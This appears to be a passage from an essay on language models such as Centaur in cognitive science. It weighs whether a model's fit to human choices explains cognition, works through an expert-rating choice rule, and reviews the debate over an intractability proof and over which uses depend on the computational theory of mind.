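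In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case against treating Centaur's fit as evidence of how people think. On a standard learning task, they found that other language models came close to matching Centaur's fit when given a description of the task but no training on it. If several different systems fit the same choices about equally well, the fit cannot show which of them, if any, works as people do. A match between people and a single model shows at most one possible way of producing those choices. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend comparing many models that differ in known ways, on experiments designed to separate rival theories.

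### From a prediction to an explanation

A model that explains nothing can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues showed this using an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether four experts rated each one good or bad. The experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings, and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This strategy fitted people's choices better than three older ones, including Take the Best, but Centaur predicted the choices better than any of them.

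The researchers looked at the ten choices with the largest gap. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer good ratings, which a more reliable expert had favoured. For example, suppose the first and fourth experts like product A, and the second, third and fourth like product B. Counting gives A 2 points and B 3. Take the Best, with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for the four experts, gives A 1.125 and B 0.875.

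Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two scores. If Take the Best has weight *w*, A's lead is 0.25*w* − (1 − *w*) = 1.25*w* − 1. B is therefore ahead until *w* reaches 0.8, but its lead shrinks as *w* rises, so a choice of A is no longer very unlikely under the model. On a measure where lower is better, DeepSeek's strategy scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new rule 71.7. The new rule is also short enough for anyone to read, and it implies that people combine two ways of judging.

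The researchers used Centaur to find out which choices were predictable, and it could serve that purpose whatever its inner workings. They worked out the new rule themselves. Without such a step, scientists who could not understand the brain end up with a model of it that they cannot understand either, as The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* points out.

### Computation as a tool for theory

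Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues object to treating systems like this as candidate minds. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they accept that it is useful to think of cognition as computation, but reject what they call makeism, the view that engineers can therefore build a mind by computational means and that building one would amount to understanding it. They want psychologists to use AI for concepts, proofs and simulations that help develop theories, and they describe existing systems as decoys that are making our understanding of cognition worse.

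Their paper contains a proof that producing human-like behaviour by machine learning is intractable, meaning that no fast method can always succeed at it. They imagine an engineer with an ideal supply of data, where each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. From this data, a learning method has to find a program, within a length limit, that behaves as a person might slightly more often than guessing would.

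If a fast method could always do this, it could also distinguish data that some short program reproduces perfectly from data on which no short program beats guessing. One would run the method and check whether the program it found beat guessing. Complexity theorists had already shown, on a standard assumption much like P ≠ NP, that no fast method can always make this distinction. So no fast method can always solve the learning problem.

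Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviours, but an engineer needs one that works for the pattern people actually produce. He adds that any repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and consider that each learning system learns some patterns more easily than others.

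This objection is convincing because the same reasoning, applied to photographs and labels instead of situations and behaviours, would seem to rule out learning to recognise cats, which neural networks do very well. The proof therefore does not show that machine learning cannot produce a human-like system.

The objection that such models predict without explaining does not depend on the proof. In Radboud University's announcement of a 2026 paper by van Rooij and Guest, the researchers compared AI models with tide tables, which predict high water but do not explain it. The comparison fits Centaur as it stands, but not the rule about expert ratings, which describes how people use the ratings and could turn out to be false.

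### Which uses depend on CTM

Whether a modeller can stay neutral about CTM depends on what the model is for.

| Use of a model | What has to be true | Does it depend on CTM? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting choices in familiar kinds of experiment | People go on behaving as they did in the data | No |
| Finding choices that a theory should be able to predict but doesn't | The model uses information that the participants had | No |
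| Standing in for participants when planning an experiment | The model behaves like people when it acts by itself | No |
| Explaining why people succeed at a task | People's responses depend on the situation as the function requires, in new cases too | No, though for Egan the brain must compute the function |
| Explaining how people do the task | The model's steps correspond to causes in the mind | Only for that task, and only if the steps are computations |
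| Showing that thinking in general is computation | Computational models explain how people think in every area, and rival models do not | Yes, since this use is an argument for CTM |

Researchers already use such models for prediction. For example, *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) uses models like Centaur to predict how programmers understand code. A wrong view about the nature of thought would not make these predictions less accurate.

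The fifth use is the first that is not fully neutral about whether cognition is computation. A psychologist who says that a child adds by counting up is describing steps in the child's head. If those steps are operations on mental symbols, she has accepted the classical theory for counting. She can still agree with Fodor that the theory fails for other thinking, such as working out why the kitchen floor is wet. Only the sixth use requires showing that Fodor was wrong.
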